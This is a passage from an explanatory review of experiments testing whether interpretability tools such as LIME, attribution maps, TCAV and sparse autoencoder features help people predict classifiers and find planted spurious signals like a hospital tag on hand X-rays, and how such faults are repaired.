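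Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this defence on 323 online workers. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People who saw feature visualizations were right about 67 percent of the time, and those who saw real photographs as references did equally well. Guessing would give 50 percent, but people who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, so the visualizations added only about seven points.

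A much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network, and newer networks were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing the two new photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the extreme ends of the unit's range. Accuracy dropped sharply with real photographs and fell almost to chance with feature visualizations. The earlier scores of 80 or 90 percent therefore describe how well people understand a unit's most extreme responses, which are a small part of what it does.

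### Newer tests with people

These image studies are now mostly of historical interest because the networks and visualization methods have changed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, a newer kind of feature visualization, in which 174 people chose between two images for units in three networks. The visualization method and the network both affected how often people chose correctly, so results for an older method may not apply to newer ones.

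In most of these studies, the explanations could fail because they were unfaithful or because people couldn't use them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these two causes by inventing the data and the AI, so they knew which region a correct heatmap would highlight. Their 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted whether the simulated AI would choose class A or B. Depending on the group, the highlighting had a 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent overlap with the region that decided the answer. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it.

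Accuracy was lower at 70 percent overlap than at 100, but it didn't fall further at 55, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Small improvements in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users. Faithfulness alone wasn't enough, since only some participants predicted well even with perfectly correct heatmaps.

When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used, some who had predicted accurately described the wrong one. A wrong rule can give the right answers on the test graphs but may fail when the data change. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Users normally can't tell how correct a heatmap is, so they can't safely rely on the feeling that they understand it.

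### Predicting a model and changing its answer

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), a text study with 173 participants, also found a gap between predicting a model and understanding it. Its models distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with nearly 90 percent accuracy, while people manage only about 60 percent. The task is a good test because participants can't predict the model simply by classifying the reviews themselves.

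For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer. They then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that answer, without changing what the review said about the stay, and watched the confidence change as they typed. Most groups also saw the important words highlighted after guessing on the 20 training reviews, but no one saw highlights on the ten test reviews. The table gives the results for BERT, a neural language model.

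| Help during training | Answers predicted (%) | Average drop in confidence from edits at test (points) | Answers reversed by edits at test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

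None of the differences in prediction is statistically significant. In a separate comparison, explanations didn't significantly improve prediction even for a simple linear model, whose word weights describe it completely. But the cue words clearly helped people edit. The linear imitation's weights alone gave a smaller and less certain benefit, and Integrated Gradients helped only while the highlights were on screen.

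The arithmetic of a linear model shows how this can happen. Its score for "fake" is a weighted sum over the words in the review:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

To predict the answer, participants have to judge whether the whole sum is above or below a threshold, which takes some idea of most of the weights. They can lower the score just by finding one word with a large positive weight and deleting it. They also got several attempts at editing, with feedback (7.5 edits per review on average), but only one guess at the answer.

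The cue words also had the advantage of applying to every review, so participants could remember and reuse them. LIME and Integrated Gradients highlighted words in one review at a time, so participants had to work out which ones would matter in other reviews.

For someone inspecting the hand X-ray network, editing may be the more relevant skill. Someone who knows only that the tag raises the score for "pre-puberty" can test the network by covering the tag. An explanation that fails a prediction test may therefore still help people find faults. But the failure counts against the stronger claim that the explanation lets people know what the model will do, which they need to know to decide when to rely on it.

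### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use another model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to predict the first, with and without explanations, and uses the gain in accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations are to people.

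Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a language model used in place of people can largely ignore the explanations. They asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50 percent. With only a task description and the class names, language models scored above 70 percent on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Perhaps the same texts confuse both kinds of model. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly.

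When the class names were replaced with labels such as "Class 1", the task became impossible to solve directly, but the best "explanation" just revealed which class each label stood for, without describing how the classifier works. A good score on an automated test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

### Features that stay silent

Feature dashboards invite a prediction too. If every passage on a page about a language-model feature is a harmful request, the reader will expect the feature to be active on other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked how often this expectation is right. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it, had a language model write ten new passages of the same kind, and ran these through the original model:

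sensitivity = new passages that activate the feature / all new passages

The writing model received the passages without a label, so a low score can't result from a bad label. In early trials, adding automatic labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

Most features did well, but of 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were flawed, human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it.

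The top examples can't reveal this problem, because a passage that leaves the feature inactive never appears among them. They give the reader an idea of the first of these two probabilities, but someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm needs the second:

P(harmful request | feature active)

P(feature active | harmful request)

A feature can give few false alarms and still miss four out of five harmful requests. Experiments that switch the feature off have a similar limit, because they show how the model handles the inputs that activate the feature, not how it handles harmful requests in general.

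One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature and training penalises having both active. This may partly explain why average sensitivity was lower for autoencoders with a million features (0.85 to 0.87) than for those with about 65,000 (0.92 to 0.94).

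Tian and colleagues could test only features that were fairly common and still active on short extracts, which excluded 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders. The figure of 82 out of 1,347 therefore can't be generalized to all features that look clear on a dashboard. A developer who wants to rely on a particular feature can run the same check by writing new passages that fit the dashboard and counting how many activate the feature.

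## Experiments with planted faults

People who predict a model's answers badly can still notice that it relies on a hospital tag, so the ability to find faults has to be tested separately. To do this, researchers plant a fault in a model during training and check whether a visual explanation reveals it. Because they know what the fault is, they can also count the times the explanation fails to reveal it, which case reports leave out.

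### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known test of this kind comes from the paper that introduced LIME, the method that greys out patches of an image and records how the score changes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

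Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of a classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority which students had mentioned snow or the background.

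| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

After seeing the explanations, fewer students trusted the flawed classifier, and nearly all could name its fault. But 17 students had distrusted it before seeing any explanation, and 12 had already suggested snow, along with other patterns. Both of the classifier's errors pointed to snow, so a careful student could work out the fault from the photographs alone.

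The experiment also had no control group, since all the students saw explanations before answering a second time. Some might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway, and repeating a question after showing new material suggests that the answer should change. *Sparks of Explainability* raises another possibility, that explanations simply make people pay more attention to the task. It describes later tests that controlled for this by giving some participants uninformative explanations, which made them worse at predicting the classifier. Extra attention is therefore probably not the main reason explanations help in such tests, but the results don't show how much of the change in the wolf experiment came from LIME.

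The lack of a good classifier for comparison matters even more for the question of trust, because the results could be the same if the greyed-out photographs made students suspicious of any classifier.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues does include a better model. Two classifiers sorted old newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those are about atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages, and the other from a copy with many misleading words like this removed. The researchers tested both on web pages about the two subjects, where words from the headers don't help.

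| Accuracy on | Original classifier (%) | Cleaned classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup test messages | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| Web pages about religion | 57.3 | 69.0 |

A developer who relied on the usual test score would pick the wrong classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages, with up to six important words for each message, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and message selection method had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier under all conditions, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and a program chose the messages for them.

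That program looks for messages whose explanations cover many important words without repeating one another. If W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of message i, the word's overall importance is

I_j = √( Σᵢ |W_ij| )

The program picks messages one at a time, always adding the one that most increases the total importance of the words covered so far. A word counts only once, so after one message has shown "Posting", another message with the same word adds little. People did clearly better with these messages than with random ones, so the choice of examples can matter as well as the explanation method.

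This experiment had no group without explanations either. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still didn't notice its serious problems, so the explanations probably helped. The task was also easier than inspecting a single model, as a radiologist with one network would have to, because participants knew they had to choose between two classifiers and only had to judge which one used more sensible words.

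In a simulation, the researchers replaced the participants with a program. They added ten meaningless features to a collection of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 percent of one class's reviews and 20 percent of the other's, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percent on the validation data but by at least 5 percent on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any of the ten features that appeared in an explanation, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on them. LIME helped it choose correctly more often than a simpler method did. However, the simulated user always recognised a meaningless feature in an explanation, which real people may fail to do.

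### Different kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested a wider range of faults, which they sort by where the fault enters:

- Data faults include backgrounds that predict the label and training images with wrong labels.
- Model faults include a bug that resets some of the trained weights to random values.
- Test-time faults include images of a kind the model never trained on, or images prepared differently from the training images.

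To plant a data fault, researchers pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97 percent of pictures with no animal in them as sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then checked whether 15 kinds of attribution map coloured the background. They used structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look, from close to 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. Compared with an ideal map that colours only the background, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while squared SmoothGrad and a related method scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient reference that accounts for how each method colours the background when no animal is present. That reference may be too lenient, since it comes partly from the method under test, but most of the maps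 did show the fault.

Maps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10 percent of the training images and compared each image's map with the map from a network that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have trouble telling from a map that a label was wrong. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect, were more promising in a brief test. A developer using them would have to check about 11 percent of the training set on average to find mislabelled images.

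Similar-looking maps can also come from very different networks. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.7, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001). Perhaps both maps mostly trace the outline of the garment, which is what a viewer notices.

### The 54 quality testers

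The same researchers asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifiers in this part distinguished ten breeds of dog. To plant the background fault, the researchers paired each breed with its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles and a waterfall for Saint Bernards. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows their median ratings.

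| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper's appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad with random labels, which is impossible with a median of 2, so one figure must be wrong. Either way, participants firmly rejected the model with random labels. They also rejected a network with a randomly reset final layer and a sound network that had to classify breeds it had never seen.

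When participants explained these rejections, they overwhelmingly cited the wrong labels and rarely the maps. This is sensible, but it gives little evidence that the maps helped. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that ordinary performance figures already catch faults that make a model's answers wrong, so explanations are most needed for models that are right for the wrong reasons.

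The background fault is of that kind, because the photographs in the study had the same backgrounds as the training images. Most participants said that the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems a little harsh for Gradient and SmoothGrad, where the faulty model's median rating was two points lower than the sound model's. With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one (a mean of 3.05 against 2.81).

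It isn't certain that the maps caused the lower ratings, because no group rated the models without maps and participants could see the odd backgrounds for themselves. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise dog breeds. Lay people can't check a label on a hand X-ray, so they might pay more attention to the map, though they wouldn't necessarily read it any better.

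### Tags, stripes and blur

The hand X-ray networks come from a 2022 study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a pair of vertical stripes and a slight background blur that a viewer is unlikely to notice. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

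They used the spurious score to check that each faulty network had learned its signal. Suppose a developer takes 200 untagged X-rays that the network does not classify as "pre-puberty" and pastes the tag onto all of them. If 180 change to "pre-puberty", the score is 180/200 = 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.85, so the network counts as spurious. A score of 0.5 would also be worrying in a hospital, but the study left out networks that scored between 0.1 and 0.85. Its results therefore apply to very strong faults, and weaker ones are probably harder to see.

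The researchers then compared attribution maps from faulty and sound networks. Write F(x) for the faulty network's map of image x, N(x) for the sound network's map, and sim for structural similarity. Let x⁺ be an image with the signal, x⁻ the same image without it, and G an ideal map that colours only the signal. Their four measures are:

known signal = sim( F(x⁺), G )

unknown signal = sim( F(x⁻), N(x⁻) )

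false alarm = sim( N(x⁺), F(x⁺) )

false alarm against the ideal map = sim( N(x⁺), G )

The known-signal measure should be high, because the faulty network's map of a tagged image ought to highlight the tag. The unknown-signal measure covers the case where a developer has only untagged images. If it is high, the faulty network's maps look like those of a sound network, so the developer cannot use them to spot the fault. High values on the false-alarm measures mean that maps make a sound network look faulty. As a rough guide, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

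| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
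| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps clearly coloured the tag when it was present, but largely missed the blur even on blurred images. They also coloured the tag for networks that didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the sound networks' gradient maps matched the ideal map for a faulty network slightly better (0.76) than the faulty networks' own maps did (0.71). So colour on the tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. Maps may tend to highlight sharp, high-contrast objects like printed letters whether or not the network uses them.

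Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal measure that the maps don't reveal the fault on clean images. The figures support this well for guided back-propagation. For the other methods, the similarity is 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own guide, so the faulty networks' maps did look different from the sound ones'. But maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and a developer usually has only one network to look at. She would notice the fault only if something in the map looked wrong, and these images contain no tag for the map to highlight.

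### Concept scores and training images

The researchers also tested TCAV, the concept-score method. A radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, and the researchers added the planted signals as further concepts. They then tested statistically whether the scores of faulty and sound networks came from different distributions.

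The test detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but it didn't detect the blur even when it was listed. For the six medical concepts, the scores of the faulty and sound networks were not significantly different, so a developer who tested only those would have had no warning of the tag. But TCAV avoided false alarms, which gives it an advantage over the maps if the developer already suspects the right signal.

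Influence functions had a similar limitation. More of the top-ranked training images carried the tag when the test image did, so a developer would see this pattern only if she chose a tagged test image.

One common quality measure for these rankings even gives the faulty network a better score. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. When the test image shows a tagged hand, the ranking puts other tagged hands near the top, and the score rises because all of those are pre-pubertal. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence in a faulty model.

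### With and without a warning

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, again from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. An asterisk in the table of medians marks results the researchers report as statistically significant.

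| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and had received a warning rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. A rating of 3 might lead a careful developer to investigate further, but it doesn't amount to rejecting the model.

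The drop from 4 to 3 could mean that people detected the fault, or just that the explanations made them more cautious. If they detected the fault, they should have rated the faulty model lower than the sound one. People who saw training images gave both models a 3, so general caution seems to be the better explanation for their ratings. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the rating stayed at 4 for the sound model and dropped to 3 only for the faulty one, which suggests that people detected the fault to some extent even without a warning.

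This evidence is weak, because a median on a five-point scale can shift by a whole point when a few people change their answers. The reported tests compare explanations within each kind of model and don't directly measure whether an explanation helps people tell faulty models from sound ones. On the medians alone, however, the conclusion that these methods are ineffective without a warning looks slightly too pessimistic for SmoothGrad and TCAV.

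A warning can also reduce trust in good models. Among people who saw only predictions, it lowered the sound model's median rating from 4 to 3 but left the faulty model's at 4. Among people who saw TCAV scores, it lowered both medians by a point. The faulty model's median now meant rejection, but the gap between the models stayed the same, so it's hard to tell whether the warning helped people read the scores or simply lowered all their ratings.

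### Why the results conflict

The wolf experiment and the 2022 study seem to disagree about whether explanations reveal faults. Adebayo and colleagues explain the conflict by prior suspicion, since most of the earlier successes involved signals that the researchers already knew or suspected. That is probably part of the answer, but two other differences matter as well: how visible the signal is, and whether it appears in the images people inspect. Roughly,

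P(fault found) = P(signal appears in the inspected inputs) × P(explanation shows it, if it appears) × P(viewer recognises it as a fault, if shown)

The planted fault was easier to find in the wolf experiment because half of the ten photographs had snow, LIME could show the snow as patches of the photograph, and the students had learned about misleading correlations in their courses. In the 2022 study, viewers could not see the tag in untagged X-rays, and the maps rarely showed the blur even when it was present.

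People can sometimes notice a fault without already suspecting it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the caption on horse photographs. The caption was easy to see, common in the images they inspected, and obviously not part of a horse. Prior suspicion matters more when a signal is rare or hard to notice, because people then use that suspicion to choose inputs and decide which concepts to test.

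Idahl and colleagues show how much the choice of inputs can matter. They took a collection of film reviews and removed every negative review that contained the word "movie", so a model could learn that "movie" means a positive review. On test reviews with this word, the trained model's accuracy dropped to 47.5 percent, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3 percent of the reviews contained the word. The chance of coming across at least one of them among n random reviews is therefore below

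1 − (1 − 0.033)ⁿ

This comes to about 29 percent for 10 reviews and 49 percent for 20. A developer would need to read about 90 reviews for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to notice the highlighted word and realise it was a problem. Experiments that show people only inputs with the planted signal skip this search, so they can make an explanation seem more useful than it would be in practice. A program could shorten the search by grouping similar explanations, or by picking varied ones as Ribeiro and colleagues' program did.

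The planted signal also has to be realistic. Idahl and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset in which researchers inserted the word "text" at a random place in positive reviews and "video" in negative ones. The resulting sentences are often ungrammatical, so a person could find the fault by reading a few examples. The "movie" version leaves every sentence as its author wrote it. Idahl and colleagues also recommend testing the model on data without the planted pattern, where its accuracy should drop if it has learned the signal.

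For the hand X-rays, a developer should therefore include tagged images in the inspection, generate the map for "pre-puberty" and, if the map colours the tag, check that result by pasting the tag onto other X-rays.

### A white circle on sunglasses

A more recent test shows that a map can miss a planted fault even when the signal is in the image. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to draw attribution maps for a classifier. Training rewards maps whose most strongly coloured regions quickly lower the classifier's score when removed and quickly raise it when added to a blank image. Once trained, the second network can draw a map in about 0.02 seconds.

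The researchers added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and briefly retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100 percent. They had chosen sunglasses because the classifier's original accuracy on them was low, so the increase strongly suggests that the classifier used the circle. Pasting the circle onto images of other objects, as the spurious score requires, would have been a more direct check.

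The network that draws the maps had learned from the original classifier, before the circle was added. Its first maps highlighted ordinary features of the class rather than the circle. The researchers then used the altered classifier's responses to adjust the network for up to five steps on each image, and the highlighting gradually moved to the circle.

A developer who retrains a classifier but keeps using the old map-drawing network could therefore get a reassuring map that reflects the classifier before retraining. The adjustment fixes this and adds little time (three steps take about half a second per image with a similar classifier). However, the evidence is only example images from one class, and no viewers took part, so it shows that a map can reveal the circle but not how often people would notice it.

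### Automatic discovery

If people struggle because they don't know what to look for, a program could search for suspicious signals instead. ACE, an earlier attempt at this, cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts for TCAV, so the user doesn't have to name any concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

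In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, to break down an image network's activity into features. For a class such as "hummingbird", they first find a feature that strongly raises the class score. For every feature that feeds into that one, they then measure how strong the connection is and how often both are active on images of the class.

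| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | Causal | Spurious |
| Weak connection | Shared with other classes | (not a concern) |

The method is based on the idea that a network shouldn't depend heavily on something that seldom appears with the object. It flagged bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", both of which earlier research had also identified as spurious. The results are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues show them for only two classes, and agreement with known faults doesn't measure how many others the method misses.

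The hospital tag would be a difficult case. If every pre-pubertal hand in the data has the tag, the tag feature and the "pre-puberty" feature are often active together, so the method would label the tag as causal. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining images from three collections. To do the same for the X-rays, a developer would need images of pre-pubertal hands from hospitals that don't use the tag.

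For text, *UNMASK* (2026) looks for cases where a cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose that "movie" usually goes with positive reviews. The program takes negative reviews that contain the word and counts how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive. It then compares this rate with the rate when the word is absent:

z = (r_present − r_absent) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reviews with and without the word, and r is the overall rate for both groups together. As an invented example, suppose the classifier labels as positive 30 of 100 negative reviews that contain "movie" and 100 of 1,000 that don't. Then z is about 5.9, and a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. The program then runs a test that takes more computation, generating altered texts to check whether the word causes the answer.

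This screening also has trouble with perfect shortcuts. In Idahl and colleagues' version of the film reviews, no negative training review contains "movie", so there are no counterexamples to count. The same is true of a tag that appears only on pre-pubertal hands. Somebody has to collect or create the missing counterexamples. If that happens only after the screening, the program can discard the most reliable shortcuts before testing them.

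Other programs use images and text to describe what they find. *DEXTER* (2025) generated both for the five most active features behind one network's answer "dog sled", and an existing catalogue lists all five as spurious. In a user study, 100 online participants were less likely to say that DEXTER's images failed to match the regions the classifier attended to than to say this of a competing method's images. The study didn't test whether people can use the images to find a fault they didn't expect.

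Automatic discovery can reduce the number of images a person has to inspect, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out what each concept means. Rarity alone doesn't show that a concept is a fault, because an uncommon sign of disease might also appear in few patients and be strongly connected to a diagnosis.

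## Experiments on repairing a model after inspection

Suppose a developer has seen colour on the hospital tag, pasted the tag onto other hand X-rays and confirmed that it makes the network answer "pre-puberty". She can act on this diagnosis in several ways:

- Remove the cause, by blanking out the tags or leaving out the tagged images.
- Add counterexamples, such as X-rays of older hands with the tag.
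- Penalise the network during training for responding to the part of the image where the tag is.
- Edit the trained network, by changing some of its weights or switching off units that respond to the tag.

Researchers have tested all four, mostly on spurious signals that they planted or already knew about, so they can check whether the repaired model still uses those signals.

### Removing words

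In an early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no background in machine learning to repair the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". Each worker saw LIME's explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words.

Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers cleaned each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work.

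The researchers measured accuracy on a separate collection of web pages about religion, which the workers didn't know existed. Accuracy improved over the rounds, and the classifiers became more alike. The improvement was larger when a program chose varied messages for the workers than when the messages were random. When the program chose, the workers deleted about 200 words to produce each final classifier, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

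The workers never saw the test pages, so this is good evidence of a real repair. It's less clear how much LIME contributed, because no comparison group chose words without seeing explanations, such as from a list of each class's most common words. Features are also unusually easy to remove from text, since deleting "Posting" from the vocabulary removes it from every message, and images have no such vocabulary.

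### Measuring a repair

An improvement of five points means more for a model that was 90 percent accurate than for one that was 50 percent accurate. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, therefore measure the share of errors that a repair removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

If accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, the gain is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, so three quarters of the errors are gone. A negative gain means the model got worse.

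The gain depends heavily on the test set. Cleaning the training data by hand raised the accuracy of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier from 57.3 to 69.0 percent on the web pages, removing about a quarter of the errors (a gain of 0.27). On the original newsgroup test, it lowered accuracy from 94.0 to 88.6 percent and nearly doubled the errors (a gain of −0.90). Bender and colleagues calculate gain on test data without the artificial correlation, which is the right choice for finding out whether the model still depends on it.

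### Penalising attention to the wrong region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the correction into training. For each training image n, a person marks the pixels that shouldn't matter. The value A_nd is 1 for a marked pixel d and 0 for the others. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the θᵢ are the weights. The first term is the ordinary training error, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term grows when a tiny change to a marked pixel would change the network's probabilities, so training pushes the gradient at marked pixels towards zero. The number λ₁ sets how much the middle term counts.

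The penalty acts on the slope of the network's response, which isn't the same as the response itself. Let t be the visibility of the hospital tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a full tag, and suppose that the network's output depends on the tag's pixels only through

s(t) = 3t² − 2t³

The slope of this function is 6t − 6t², which is zero at t = 0 and at t = 1. If every training image has either no tag or a full one, the penalty is zero, and a gradient map shows nothing at the tag. But adding the tag still raises s from 0 to 1, so the behaviour that worried the developer remains. This example proves only that the penalty allows such a solution, not that training tends to produce it. Pasting the tag onto untagged images would show whether a trained model had learned it.

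Penalties can also reduce accuracy. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a handwritten digit with a meaningless block above or below it to test a penalty based on Integrated Gradients. The penalty reduced their measure of the network's reliance on the block by only 5 percent, while accuracy fell from 99.2 to 94.1 percent. This penalty was meant to make attributions more robust in general, so one that used a person's marks might have done better.

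A newer penalty, RR-ClArC, works on the network's internal activity instead of the input pixels. It compares images with and without the spurious signal to find a direction in that activity that represents the signal, then penalises the network's sensitivity along that direction. This method doesn't require marking pixels, which is impossible for signals such as an object's size, but it does require examples already labelled as containing the signal.

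### Counterexamples made by altering images

A developer may not have X-rays of older hands with the tag, or of young hands without it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, generate the missing images from the ones they have. For a tagged hand that the network calls pre-pubertal, the procedure would be:

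1. Change the image step by step in the direction that lowers the score for "pre-puberty". A diffusion model, which is a network that turns noise into realistic images, keeps the result realistic.
2. Restore the original pixels wherever possible, so that only a few things change.
3. Stop when the network gives a different answer.
4. Start again from the original, but block the change already found, to see whether another change also works.
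5. Show the original and the altered image to a "teacher", who decides whether the feature that really determines the class has changed.
6. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training data with its original label, and retrain.

If the tag has disappeared but the bones look the same, the teacher keeps the label "pre-puberty". The network then has to learn that untagged hands can also be pre-pubertal. If the bones have changed, the network's new answer is correct.

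The search uses a smoothed copy of the network because the original's gradients often lead to tiny changes that flip the answer but mean nothing to a person. In a test on simple synthetic images, the search without smoothing flipped the network's answer for only 2 percent of them.

The table shows average group accuracy on five datasets. This is the mean of four accuracies, one for each class with and without the spurious signal. A network that used only the signal would score about 50 percent. The last column is calculated from the accuracies before the repair and after the counterexamples.

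| Real feature / spurious signal | Before (%) | Random alterations (%) | RR-ClArC (%) | Counterexamples (%) | Gain from counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square / of the background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 0.89 |
| Smile / copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 0.58 |
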